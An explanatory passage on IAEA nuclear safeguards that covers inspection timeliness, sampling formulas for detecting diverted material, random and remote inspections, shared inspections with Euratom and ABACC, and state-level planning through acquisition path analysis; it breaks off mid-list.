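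A month is longer than the estimated one to three weeks needed to convert pure compounds of highly enriched uranium. If inspectors came on the first of every month, a thief could take the material on the second and convert it before they returned. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the principle, from an earlier edition of the glossary, that detection time should correspond roughly to conversion time. The monthly goal is therefore a compromise, though the conversion times assume a well-prepared state.

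By the same principle, the IAEA's conversion times would call for checking the plutonium in spent fuel every one to three months and low enriched uranium every three to twelve months. The spent fuel therefore determines how often inspectors would need to check an ordinary power reactor.

Inspection frequency depends on the type of material. Once a site holds a significant quantity, holding more hardly changes the frequency, so stores with 10 kg and 1,000 kg of plutonium both need monthly checks. If two inspectors spend two days at a store every month (a hypothetical schedule), they use 48 person-days a year, almost the whole allowance for a sealed store. A second store in another city would double the days and the travel, even if it were small.

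The goal and the ceiling can conflict. A laboratory with 125 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent has one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, for which the goal is a month. But it has only 5 effective kilograms, so the template allows just one routine inspection a year.

The earlier glossary allowed longer detection times in a state where the IAEA had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity, because a state without secret conversion plants can't use stolen material as quickly. Much of the agency's later state-by-state planning is based on this reasoning.

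### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely need to measure everything in a store. If a store contains 1,000 cans with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each, a thief would have to empty ten cans to collect a significant quantity of 8 kg, and leave the empty cans or dummies on the shelves. The inspector only has to find one of those ten to raise the alarm.

Let N be the number of items in the store, d the number that a violator must falsify, and n the number that the inspector draws at random. The chance that the sample misses the first falsified can is (N − n)/N. If it has missed that one, the chance that it also misses the second is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on through all d cans. When d is small compared with N, each of these fractions is close to 1 − n/N, so the chance of missing every one of them is approximately

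(1 − n/N)^d

The inspectorate decides how large a chance of missing the theft it will accept, and calls this β. Setting the expression equal to β and solving for n gives

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA rounds the result up to a whole number. It calculates d by dividing the amount it wants to detect, here 8 kg, by the average amount in each item, and rounds that up too.

With N = 1,000, d = 10 and β = 0.05, the formula gives 259, so an inspector who checks about a quarter of the cans has a 95 percent chance of detecting the theft of a single significant quantity. The exact calculation gives 258. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, which came out of the IAEA's review of its statistical methods, reports that in every case relevant to safeguards, the exact sample is the same size as the formula's or up to three items smaller, so the approximation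 never gives inspectors too small a sample.

A β of 0.05 is stricter than the IAEA's usual levels. Its glossary gives 20, 50 and 90 percent as the common low, medium and high detection probabilities. The choice has a large effect on the workload:

| Chance of detection | 1,000 items, 10 falsified | 10,000 items, 10 falsified | 10,000 items, 100 falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 221 | 23 |
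| 50% | 67 | 670 | 70 |
| 90% | 206 | 2,057 | 228 |
| 95% | 259 | 2,589 | 296 |

At the medium level, inspectors would check 67 cans instead of 259. If they drew a fresh random sample of 67 every quarter and the thief left the gap in place, they would have an even chance of detecting it at the first visit and a 94 percent chance of detecting it within four visits. They would check 268 cans in all, about as many as in one large yearly sample, but would make three more trips.

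A thief could take only part of the plutonium from each can, such as half from each of 20 cans or 5 percent from each of 200. A quick radiation check might miss this, so the inspector would need a more exact instrument. But because the thief has tampered with more cans, the inspector can check a smaller sample. For the same 95 percent chance of detection, the formula gives 140 cans in the first case and 15 in the second.

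Inspectors can combine these checks in what the IAEA calls a nested sampling plan. Of the 259 cans, they might send samples from 15 for laboratory analysis, measure another 125 with an instrument that can detect a half-empty can, and give the remaining 119 only the quick check. This plan uses the slowest and most expensive method on the fewest cans while still guarding against all three ways of stealing 8 kg.

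### A theft of fixed size and a theft of fixed share

When the population grows from 1,000 cans to 10,000, the result depends on what happens to d.

If the cans still hold 0.8 kg each, a thief still needs to empty only ten of them, but those ten are now 0.1 percent of the store instead of 1 percent. The inspector has to check more cans to find something rarer, so the sample rises tenfold to 2,589. Sampling still spares the inspector about three quarters of the measurements, but that proportion doesn't improve as the store grows.

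If d instead grows with the population, so that the violator must falsify 100 cans out of 10,000, the sample is only 296. For a million cans with 10,000 falsified, it is 300. When 1 percent of the items are falsified, about 300 random draws have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, however many items there are.

The IAEA's samples mostly have to grow with the amount of material, because the significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg whether a country has one tonne or fifty. They grow much less when only the number of items increases. If an operator repackages the same 800 kg of plutonium into 10,000 cans of 0.08 kg, a thief has to empty 100 cans to get 8 kg, and the sample rises only from 259 to 296.

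Both results follow from the formula for a 95 percent chance of detection. When d is large, the formula comes close to three times N/d, and N/d is roughly the number of significant quantities in the store. The 800 kg store contains 100 significant quantities, so its sample cannot exceed about 300, however the operator packages the material. For an 8,000 kg store, which contains 1,000, the limit is about 3,000. The amount of measurement within a store therefore depends on how much material it holds, while the amount of travel depends on the number of sites.

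Under a flat budget, the chance of detecting a theft falls as the store grows. Suppose inspectors have time to check only 259 cans. If the store holds 1,000 cans, they have a 95 percent chance of detecting the theft of 8 kg. With 2,000 cans the chance is about 75 percent, and with 10,000 it is 23 percent. The yearly reports would list the same number of visits and cans checked in all three cases.

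The ceiling on inspection days rises with the square root of the material at a site, so a tenfold increase in material raises it only about threefold, while the sample needed to detect a theft of fixed size rises tenfold. Inspectors at a plutonium plant that expanded far enough would have much less time for each measurement. The agency can avoid this by sealing cans that inspectors have verified, which removes them from the population to be sampled at the next visit if the seals are intact.

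In any other kind of inspection, including interviews with a sample of people, how much sampling can save also depends on whether the smallest serious violation stays the same size as the population grows.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula is valid only if the sample is random, the test of each item is reliable, and all the items hold about the same amount of nuclear material.

Inspectors can make a sample non-random without meaning to, for example by skipping cans at the back of a high shelf because they take an hour to reach. An operator who notices can divert plutonium from that shelf, and checking more cans elsewhere will not reveal it. The operator must also not know the selection in advance, or they would have time to fill the gaps with borrowed material.

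Regular patterns are risky too. The glossary lists systematic sampling, which checks items at a fixed interval, alongside random sampling. Suppose inspectors check every fourth can, starting at random from the first, second, third or fourth. They check 250 cans, almost as many as the formula requires. But a thief who knows the interval can take the ten cans at positions 1, 5, 9 and so on. The inspectors will then check all ten or none, so their chance of detection is 25 percent instead of about 95. For the same reason, the IAEA also randomly chooses the facilities and dates of some inspections.

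An unreliable test lowers the chance of detection, though inspectors can sometimes make up for this by testing more cans. If the instrument recognises an empty can only half the time, a sample of 259 gives a 75 percent chance of detection, and inspectors would have to test about 518 cans to get back to 95 percent. If it recognises only one empty can in five, testing all 1,000 cans once would give an 89 percent chance. These figures assume that the instrument's errors are independent from one can to the next. If a thief has a dummy that reliably fools the instrument, testing more cans with it won't help.

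Tests can also raise false alarms. The IAEA generally accepts a false alarm probability of about 1 percent when it tests for missing material. If each can had a 1 percent chance of looking wrong when nothing was missing, a sample of 259 would produce two or three false alarms on an average visit, and a sample of 2,589 would produce about 26. Inspectors have to resolve each one, usually with a slower measurement, so a larger sample adds more work than measuring the extra items alone.

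The assumption that all items weigh the same is also generally invalid to some extent, as Jaech and Donoho of the IAEA wrote in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (1989). *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models a violator who empties as few items as possible, so the number of falsified items, and therefore the sample that inspectors need, varies with the weights of the items in the store.

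Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cans hold 1.6 kg each and the other 900 hold 0.8 kg. The average is 0.88 kg, so the formula still gives a d of 10 and a sample of 259. But the thief can take five of the large cans, and the chance of detection is then about 78 percent. Inspectors could assume the worst and set d at 5, which would require checking 451 cans. If they instead sorted the cans by weight and sampled each group separately, they could restore the 95 percent chance of detection by checking only 279 cans, 46 large and 233 small. To do this, they need an accurate list of weights before they draw the sample, and the operator supplies that list.

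Finally, some material doesn't come in separate items. In a plant that processes powder or liquid, a thief could remove plutonium and the loss might pass for measurement error. Suppose that error gives the plant's yearly balance a standard error of 3 kg, and the IAEA raises an alarm when the material unaccounted for exceeds three times that, or 9 kg. A thief who took 8 kg would set off the alarm about 37 percent of the time. If the plant doubled its throughput and the error doubled with it, the threshold would be 18 kg and the chance of an alarm about 5 percent. The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that the probability of detecting such a diversion is low at plants with very large inventories or throughputs. More visits wouldn't fix that unless the plant also measured its material more exactly or took stock more often.

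## Random visits, remote instruments and shared inspections

An inspector who flies to a power reactor to confirm that nothing has moved can easily spend more time travelling than checking. In 2022 the IAEA regularly sent about 275 inspectors into the field, out of about 870 staff in the Department of Safeguards. To use inspectors' time better, the agency makes some visits at random, leaves instruments at sites, and shares work with other inspectorates.

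### Visits on unknown dates

For decades inspectors visited a power reactor about every three months, mainly to meet the timeliness goal for spent fuel, so the operator could roughly predict when they would come. This schedule works well against a violation that leaves a lasting gap, such as a missing fuel assembly, but badly against one that the operator can start and clean up between visits, such as irradiating undeclared uranium for a few weeks.

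Suppose the inspectorate makes v visits a year on average, and a visit is equally likely on any day. If a violation leaves visible traces for T days, the chance that at least one visit falls within that time is

1 − (1 − v/365)^T

The table compares this with four visits a year on known dates and assumes an inspector who arrives in time always notices the traces.

| Traces last | Four visits on known dates | Four random visits on average | One random visit on average |
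|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0% | 28% | 8% |
| 60 days | 0% | 48% | 15% |
| 100 days | 100% | 67% | 24% |
| A year | 100% | 98% | 63% |

The zeros occur because the violator starts the day after a visit. Random visits give some chance of detecting short violations but no longer guarantee detection of long ones. So it makes sense to keep one fixed visit a year for the full stocktake, which would reveal a lasting gap, and make the others random.

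*Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) shows how to calculate, for any way of scheduling random inspections, the chance that a facility gets at least one visit a year and the chance of detecting misuse before its traces disappear. It also presents prototype planning software. Krieger is at the Jülich research centre in Germany, and several of his co-authors are IAEA staff.

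### Visits saved at power reactors

The IAEA now combines fixed and random visits under integrated safeguards, the lighter set of measures it uses in most states that have the broader conclusion. *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (Cooley, Khlebnikov et al., 2022) estimates that ending routine quarterly inspections at light water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, has saved several hundred inspection days. The paper does not include how often the agency selects a reactor for a random visit, so the rate in the following example is invented.

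A country has 20 power reactors. Under the old schedule, each gets a yearly stocktake and three interim visits that take two person-days apiece, so the interim visits use 120 person-days a year. The agency replaces the interim visits with three random draws a year, each selecting four reactors for a short-notice visit. That cuts the number of interim visits from 60 to 12 a year and the time they take from 120 person-days to 24.

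Each reactor has a 20 percent chance of selection in each of the three draws, so its chance of at least one interim visit in the year is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. Inspectors would have had a chance to notice a missing fuel assembly within about three months under the old schedule, but now there is a roughly even chance that no inspector visits until the next stocktake.

The agency therefore saves inspection days mainly by accepting a longer detection time for spent fuel in states with the broader conclusion, rather than by randomizing visits. The random visits preserve some risk of early detection.

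The agency must also keep a reactor in the random draw after visiting it. If it promised every reactor exactly one random visit a year, an operator visited in January would know that no other visit would come before the stocktake.

Random selection can also mean visiting only some sites and checking them more thoroughly. Suppose an inspectorate has 40 days for ten plants, and each visit uses two days for travel and setting up. If it visits all ten, it has two days of measurement at each, or 20 in total. If it picks five at random, it has six days at each, or 30 in total. Whether this catches more thefts depends on how effective the shorter visits are, because a plant now has only a half chance of being visited. If two days of measurement have a 20 percent chance of detecting a theft, six days have about a 49 percent chance, which halves to 24 percent and is still better than visiting every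 plant. If two days already have a 50 percent chance, six days have 88 percent, which halves to 44 percent and is worse. Random selection of sites therefore helps most when the inspectorate has so few days that short visits to every site would probably miss a theft.

### Trials at fuel plants and enrichment plants

Fuel factories are harder to inspect at random than reactors, because material passes through them all the time. An inspector who comes on a random day can check only the material on site that day. To make that a fair sample of the year's flow, the operator must keep each item there for an agreed "residence time" and declare its contents before knowing whether an inspector will come. The operator sends the declarations to a "mailbox", a record that nobody can change afterwards.

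*A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, a survey by Sanborn and Lu from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, describes three trials of this idea at factories making low enriched fuel.

- At a General Electric plant in the United States in 1989 and 1990, inspectors came at two hours' notice. They could measure fuel rods but not finished assemblies, and the plant had no mailbox. The IAEA did not reach its goal of verifying the whole flow.
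- At a Westinghouse plant in 1993, the operator declared items by fax and to a tamper-indicating computer on site. Inspectors came eight times in about six months. The trial largely succeeded, but a small percentage of items left too soon for anyone to check them.
- At the ABB Atom plant in Sweden in 1995 and 1996, the operator declared the coming week's work in advance, and inspectors could get into the process area within 30 minutes. Almost all the material was open to checks, but the inspectors did not have the resources to reach an adequate detection probability. They also could not rule out that the operator had moved material from one customer's batch to another.

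The Westinghouse problem matters more than its size suggests, because a thief who knows which items always leave before inspectors can check them will steal only from those items.

In 1983 the participants in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which negotiated an inspection method for centrifuge enrichment plants, agreed on random, unannounced visits to the halls where the centrifuges run, averaging 4 to 12 a year. The visits were meant to catch an operator secretly making highly enriched uranium, and their frequency depended on how quickly the operator could convert the plant. If conversion and production took 30 days, 12 visits a year would give a 63 percent chance of a visit in that time, and four would give 28 percent.

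Random visits create problems that a count of person-days doesn't capture. According to Sanborn and Lu, IAEA consultants who met in 1991 worried about keeping the plans confidential, about inspectors' morale, and about how the agency should report on a facility it had not selected. Inspectors also must be close enough to arrive at short notice. Cooley and colleagues credit the agency's regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo with doubling the number of inspection days inspectors can conduct and with cutting travel costs.

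Another way to save visits is to treat several plants as one zone. Inspectors take stock at all of them at about the same time and do not check the shipments between them. In a four-year Canadian trial that the IAEA reported in 1987, the zone held four uranium-processing plants and many reactors. Checking every transfer would have taken between 250 and 1,000 inspector-days a year, while the simultaneous stocktakes added eight. When the stocktakes could not be exactly simultaneous, unannounced visits guarded against plants borrowing material from each other. In a Korean trial in 1989, the zone approach halved the inspection effort at a fuel factory that supplied eight reactors. This was an easy case because only two of the reactors had fresh fuel to count.

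The consultants thought zones most promising for natural and low enriched uranium, and less so for plants that handle plutonium.

### Seals, cameras and detectors

Seals reduce the number of items an inspector has to measure. In the previous section's store of 1,000 plutonium cans, the inspector had to measure 259. If 900 of the cans are behind intact seals from an earlier visit, measuring 26 of the other 100 gives the same chance of detection. The inspector must also check the seals, but one seal can close a whole room. IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

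Cameras cover places where a seal would get in the way, such as a pond where operators move fuel. They take still pictures instead of film, which saves battery power and makes review easier (IAEA, 2016). Software picks out the images in which something moved, and an inspector compares them with the operations the plant reported. Cameras cannot detect radiation, so the agency also installs unattended instruments that measure neutrons and gamma rays, along with sensors for temperature, flow and other quantities. A camera can record a container leaving the pond, and a radiation detector can help establish whether it held spent fuel.

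None of this saves a trip if someone has to come and collect the data. In *A Modified Inspection Procedure for Light Water Reactor Safeguards*, de Montmollin and Sonnier (1986) pointed out that inspectors made their three-monthly reactor visits mainly to pick up camera records. They proposed that operators send the records to the IAEA at set times, and that the agency postpone a visit if the records showed no sign that spent fuel had left. They estimated that this would eliminate about three quarters of the interim visits without changing the inspection criteria. For the 20 reactors in the earlier example, that is 45 of the 60 interim visits.

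The IAEA began transmitting data directly from field instruments in 1998, and by 2022 it received more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states. It estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010. This is useful but small for an agency that spends about 14,000 calendar days a year in the field, even allowing for the difference between person-days and calendar days. IAEA officials told the GAO that they were increasing remote monitoring to cope with expected growth in nuclear power.

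### More work in Vienna

Remote monitoring moves work from the field to headquarters, and the amount of work depends heavily on how well the software sorts the images. Suppose each of the agency's nearly 1,400 cameras takes a picture every ten minutes (an invented interval), which makes 73.6 million pictures a year. If the software flags 1 percent of them and a reviewer spends five seconds on each, the review takes about 128 eight-hour days. If it flags 10 percent, the review takes about 1,280 days, or a year's work for five or six people. Neither figure includes the time needed to follow up on anything odd.

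Someone also has to know whether the equipment is working. Participants in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Workshop on Standardization and Integration of Unattended and Remote Monitoring Systems* (2002) described this as a growing concern as the IAEA expanded remote monitoring. If a camera fails the day after a visit, months may go unrecorded, and inspectors then have to re-verify material they had hoped to leave alone. The equipment is also expensive to buy and maintain, and the regular budget does not cover the full cost.

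Instruments also depend on the state's consent. In 2021 a sabotage attack destroyed the IAEA's cameras at Karaj, an Iranian nuclear facility. Iran did not agree to let the agency replace them until December, after months of dispute and two trips by Grossi (Al-Monitor's *Iran will permit IAEA to replace damaged cameras at nuclear site* (2021)). According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi later showed reporters a sample camera in response to Iranian claims that hackers could use the devices to spy. He said that the camera was not connected to any general network and that physical tampering would leave a trace. A camera without a connection is harder to hack, but an inspector has to collect the images in person.

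Cooley and colleagues doubt that better instruments have made safeguards more efficient. They divide the regular safeguards budget by the number of states for which the IAEA drew a conclusion, and get €0.63 million per state in 2010 and €0.78 million in 2019. They treat the ratio as almost unchanged from year to year and infer that efforts to improve the equipment had no significant effect on efficiency. This is weak evidence because the number of states barely changed, so the ratio mostly follows the budget. They concede that the ratio may be too crude, and they also write in the same paper that technology has produced substantial savings.

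The same spending per significant quantity under safeguards was about €640 in 2010 and €660 in 2019, a fall after inflation. But significant quantities are a poor measure of workload, and neither calculation can separate the effect of cameras from that of random visits. In the agency's yearly totals since 1980, more remote data streams are not associated with fewer person-days, perhaps because inspectors spent the time they saved on other field work.

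### Instruments inside the process at Rokkasho

At most sites, the agency can add cameras and seals to an existing building. This is not enough at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, which was built to dissolve spent fuel and separate the plutonium. Its design capacity is 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium, or 1,000 significant quantities.

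The square-root rule would cap routine inspection of the plant at about 2,700 person-days a year. Even without travel to Japan, that is about a fifth of the calendar days the agency spent in the field worldwide in 2018. A yearly material balance would also be of little use, because a measurement error of 1 percent would come to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The material also flows as a highly radioactive liquid through pipes and tanks behind thick shielding, so inspectors cannot go in with a hand-held detector. Instruments must be mounted on the tanks and pipes to record the liquid's level, density and radiation. Inspectors can then follow the plutonium from tank to tank throughout the year instead of relying on one large calculation at the end.

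Engineers have to plan for these instruments before the plant starts up, because radiation then makes the rooms where they would go inaccessible. The IAEA often also needs signals from sensors that the operator uses to run the process. An operator who controls a sensor could falsify its readings, so the agency must be able to authenticate them or compare them with readings from its own instrument.

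Samples still need laboratory analysis. Rokkasho has an on-site laboratory, which according to Cooley and colleagues has sped up analysis and greatly reduced the number of radioactive samples sent by air. Inspectors will also need on-site equipment at J-MOX, the plant Japan is building nearby to turn separated plutonium into reactor fuel. Much of the plutonium there will be inside closed, automated production lines, so the detectors will have to be built into the lines.

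A plant like this requires a large investment before it handles any material, and the instruments are of no use anywhere else. In return, the agency gets a continuous record that no number of visits could provide. Inspectors must still check the instruments, oversee the sampling and investigate when the readings disagree.

### Euratom, ABACC and national authorities

Both the IAEA and the European Commission inspect nuclear plants in the European Union. The Commission runs the safeguards system of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, with its own inspectors. Operators report their nuclear material accounts to the Commission, which passes them to the IAEA. A new regulation, in force since 6 July 2025, updates the reporting rules and takes what the European Commission (2025) calls a more graded approach.

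To avoid duplicating work, the IAEA and the Commission have tried since 1992 to have one inspector do each job wherever possible, and to use the same equipment and laboratories. Both can use the recordings from one camera, or one team's measurement of a can. To share work like this, they need the same understanding of each plant. The IAEA records the inspection arrangements for a plant in a document called a facility attachment, and the Commission has its own equivalent. In a statement that the Council of the EU (2025) published with the new regulation, the Commission committed to keep working with the IAEA towards up-to-date attachments for all the relevant plants.

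Argentina and Brazil founded a joint inspectorate, ABACC, in 1991 after decades of rivalry over nuclear technology. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA applies safeguards in both countries under an agreement with the two governments and ABACC. It shares equipment and coordinates inspections with ABACC, much as it does with the Commission.

The IAEA could save far more if it simply accepted its partners' results. In the early 1990s its standing advisory group on safeguards considered how far the agency could rely on national accounting systems. According to Sanborn and Lu, the group concluded that fuller use of these systems might cut costs, but that the IAEA could not delegate its responsibilities or its ability to reach independent conclusions.

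Shared inspections depend heavily on trust in the partner. Suppose a partner's inspectors measure the sample of 259 cans from the store of 1,000, and the IAEA re-measures 26 of them, chosen at random. If the partner is honest and competent, the two inspectorates together have a 95 percent chance of detecting the theft of 8 kg, and the IAEA measures only a tenth of the sample. If the partner is helping to hide the theft, only the IAEA's 26 measurements count, and the chance falls to 23 percent.

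The agency should therefore rely more on partners who would find it harder to join in a violation. A national authority belongs to the government the IAEA is checking. ABACC's inspectors come from the neighbouring country, which has strong reasons to want an honest answer, though the two governments could in principle collude. The Commission's inspectors come from many countries, so a government that wanted to cheat would need help from officials who do not answer to it. But even if Euratom never made a mistake, the IAEA would still need its own evidence, because governments outside Europe have no say over the Commission and would have little reason to accept its findings.

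Finland has all three layers. According to STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, routine inspection days by the IAEA and the Commission have fallen significantly because of the integrated approach in force there since 2008. STUK put the combined figure for the two inspectorates at about 25 days a year in both 2014 and 2017. STUK's own programme was 40 inspections and 60 inspection days a year, more than twice the international total, and was unchanged in 2019. Its accounts and checks help the other two, but the IAEA cut its inspection days because of what it had concluded about Finland as a whole. The next section describes this method of planning.

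### What inspectors notice by chance

An objection to all these methods is that the IAEA may lose what its inspectors notice beyond what they came to check, such as a new building behind the fence, a locked door that used to be open, or a newly nervous employee. A camera records only what is in front of it, and a partner's inspector may not mention a small oddity to the IAEA.

The objection is weakest for the visits the IAEA has mostly cut. Inspectors who came to a reactor every three months to collect camera records, on a date the operator could predict, were unlikely to see anything the operator wanted to hide. An inspector who arrives at two hours' notice sees the plant on an ordinary day. *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections* makes the same argument mathematically. It describes visits that are more intensive as well as unpredictable, and claims that they can meet fixed detection goals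 with less effort, though it offers only preliminary estimates for the IAEA. Some plants never had a permanent inspection presence, and *Some remarks relating to Short Notice Random Inspection (SNRI)*, a 1991 conference paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, presents random visits as a way to verify shipments where the IAEA cannot have a resident inspector.

The agency has also kept sending inspectors into the field. According to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), it carried out 2,195 inspections that year, 633 checks of facility designs and 183 visits under additional protocols, which open more places to inspectors. There were 140 such visits in 2017. Total activities rose from 2,843 to 3,011, while calendar days in the field fell slightly, from 13,744 to 13,611.5, so the average activity took about 4.5 days, down from 4.8.

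The objection has more force in a country like Finland, where two inspectorates spend about 25 days a year on routine inspections across all sites. Shorter visits also leave less time to look around. But environmental samples the IAEA took in Finland in April 2018 still led it to ask for a clarification, which it received in early 2019, according to STUK. A few other matters from that period stayed open because equipment needed maintenance. Sampling let the agency raise questions despite having few inspection days, but only about the places inspectors had sampled.

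## Planning inspections by state and by risk

For years the IAEA inspected identical reactors the same way, whichever countries they were in. Its Safeguards Criteria assumed that any state might already have all the skills and facilities it needed to make a weapon. A country with no means of extracting plutonium from spent fuel therefore got as many reactor visits as one that could extract it within months.

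The criteria also covered only declared sites. After Iraq's secret programme came to light, the Board of Governors asked the IAEA to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Staff began to evaluate each state as a whole and produced the first evaluation report in 1995.

### From facility rules to state plans

In 2001 the IAEA introduced integrated safeguards for states with the broader conclusion. Planners combined the measures in a state's safeguards agreement and its additional protocol so that inspectors could visit declared sites less often, as with the quarterly reactor visits. But the criteria remained the main basis for work at declared facilities, with adjustments for the broader conclusion, according to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), a report to the Board.

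The criteria listed what inspectors should do but left out the purpose of each task. Under the state-level concept, a term the agency first used in its safeguards report for 2004, planners begin with the purpose, such as detecting missing spent fuel before the state can extract the plutonium. They then ask how long that particular state would need and which measures would give enough warning.

Herman Nackaerts, then the IAEA's head of safeguards, gave another reason for the change. According to a May 2013 GAO report, he warned that inspectors risked treating the criteria as the goal of their work, when the goal was to find out whether a state was trying to make a weapon.

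### How the IAEA draws up a plan

For each state with a safeguards agreement, a team of IAEA staff called a state evaluation group does most of the planning. It collects the state's declarations, inspection results, and information from other sources, such as satellite images, scientific journals and other governments, and looks for contradictions among them. A satellite image might show a building that is missing from the site map the state submitted, or a journal article might describe experiments with nuclear material that the state never reported. In either case, the agency asks the state for an explanation.

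The group also considers six "state-specific factors". The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a much longer follow-up to the 2013 report, describes the list as exhaustive:

- the type of safeguards agreement, and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the state
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical abilities
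- the technical abilities of the national or regional authority that accounts for nuclear material
- whether the agency can use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring or unannounced visits
- how the state cooperates, for example whether its reports are complete and on time
- the agency's experience of safeguards in the state

Planners next work out every technically plausible route by which the state could get material for a weapon, a step called acquisition path analysis. The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The state could take uranium from the conversion plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor, and extract the plutonium at a secret plant. The analysis does not consider how the state would turn the material into a bomb. Planners also must not judge whether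 the state wants one.

Each step on a route gives the agency something to detect, called a technical objective. In the example, inspectors can look for missing uranium at the conversion plant and for signs of undeclared irradiation at the reactor. To find the workshop and the extraction plant, they need other methods, such as environmental samples from research institutes or visits under the additional protocol.

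The group then ranks these objectives. An objective gets a higher priority if the material is close to weapons use, if the state has the skills for that step, if several routes share the step, and if the agency can detect it effectively. Where possible, the group lists more than one measure for each objective to compare their costs.

Detecting any one step would expose the whole route, so the agency doesn't need a high chance of detection at every step. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, a paper by Listner, Canty and colleagues led by researchers at the Jülich research centre, multiplies the chances of missing each step to get the chance of missing the route. Suppose a route has three steps, with detection probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 percent. The chance of missing all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, so the chance of detecting the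 route is 72 percent. That would fall only to 65 percent if the agency stopped looking for the step it detects least often, compared with 44 percent if it stopped looking for the step it detects most often. The multiplication is valid only if the chances are independent, but a state that is good at hiding one step may well be good at hiding the others.

The group turns its choices into a yearly plan of work in the field and in Vienna. The agency then checks whether inspectors carried out the planned activities and whether these met the technical objectives. If questions remain, the agency can add work to the plan. An internal committee reviews the group's evaluation before the Director General reports a conclusion about the state to the Board.

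The IAEA has to pursue every objective on every route each year, except in states with the broader conclusion. In states without it, the 2013 and 2014 reports also kept the criteria as the main basis for inspections at declared facilities, so the new way of planning gives inspectors much less freedom there.

### Two states with the same reactors

In this invented example, countries A and B each have four identical power reactors with the same amount of spent fuel, and both have the broader conclusion. Country A buys its fuel abroad and has never worked on extracting plutonium. Country B has a research institute with hot cells, shielded rooms where staff handle highly radioactive material by remote control. Its chemists once separated small amounts of plutonium there, but the institute now holds almost no nuclear material.

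Both countries could extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Planners estimate that A would need four years, because it would have to learn the chemistry and build a plant, while B could adapt its hot cells and finish in one.

Inspectors will notice missing fuel at the yearly stocktake, if not before, so a theft the day after a stocktake could go unnoticed for a year. In Country A, that would still leave governments three years to respond. In Country B, the plutonium might be ready by the time inspectors counted the fuel, so B needs more visits between stocktakes, as well as visits to the institute.

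The table assumes that a stocktake takes four person-days and every other visit takes two.

| Person-days a year | A, under the criteria | B, under the criteria | A, under a state plan | B, under a state plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor stocktakes | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Other reactor visits | 24 | 24 | 4 | 16 |
| Visits to the institute | — | 2 | — | 8 |
| Visits under the additional protocol | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
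| Total | 40 | 42 | 22 | 48 |

Under the criteria, the two countries take almost the same number of days because the institute has so little material. Under the state plans, B takes more than twice as many days as A, and the total for both countries falls from 82 days to 70.

However, A could build its secret plant before touching the fuel. It could then have finished plutonium only months after the theft, so an inspector who came once a year could easily be too late. The agency can therefore safely cut visits to A's reactors only if it would probably notice the secret plant during the years of construction. It would depend on satellite images, analysts in Vienna and visits under the additional protocol to do so. This is a good reason to make the largest cuts only in states with the broader conclusion.

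### Estimating how long a route would take

The difference between A and B depends on the estimates of four years and one year, and such estimates are hard to make. In a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed historical evidence and the methods experts had proposed for acquisition path analysis. They concluded that estimates of how long a state would take to complete a route can be very uncertain and open to bias, which could make safeguards less effective and less efficient.

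Bias could affect planning even though planners are not allowed to consider a state's intentions. An analyst who thinks A is harmless may assume, without noticing, that its engineers would work slowly. Using an algorithm instead of human judgement might reduce this risk, but Kim and colleagues call the idea contentious and say it needs an evidence-based assessment.

The IAEA has since standardised the estimates through a project it started in 2019 to make its analyses more consistent. It finished revising the procedure in 2024. Experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia and Brazil, helped it define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing a significant quantity. The procedure divides routes into near-term (two years or less), medium-term (two to five years) and long-term (five years or more). Short routes that involve sensitive material, such as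 separated plutonium, get the highest detection goals. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that the results were consistent and reproducible.

Reproducible estimates can still be wrong. If the model plant's assumed processing time is too long, every analyst who uses it will overestimate how long a route takes in the same way. Broad categories make small errors less important, except near the boundaries. For example, a route estimated to take two and a half years, give or take a year, might belong in the near-term category and need more inspection.

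Listner and colleagues offer a way to decide how much detection a route needs. They grade each step from 0 to 3 for technical difficulty, time and cost, average the three grades, and add up the averages along the route. A higher total means a less attractive route. They then treat the state and the inspectorate as players in a game. If the state gains d from succeeding and loses b from being caught, and the inspectorate misses the violation with probability β, the state can expect to gain

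d × β − b × (1 − β)

Leaving false alarms aside, cheating doesn't pay if this is less than zero, which means that the chance of detection, 1 − β, has to be greater than

d / (b + d)

In the model, the most attractive route has a d of 1, and a route with twice the total has a d of 0.5. If b is 1, the inspectorate needs a detection probability above 50 percent on the first route but only above 33 percent on the second, so it can put less effort into routes that would be harder for the state. If b is 4, because the state fears the consequences more, the thresholds fall to 20 and 11 percent. But nobody can measure b, so the method is more useful for comparing routes than for deciding how many inspectors to hire.

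The method also needs the probability of detecting a secret plant, and Listner and colleagues call the estimation of that number an unsolved task. They suggest four ways to approach it, all with serious weaknesses:

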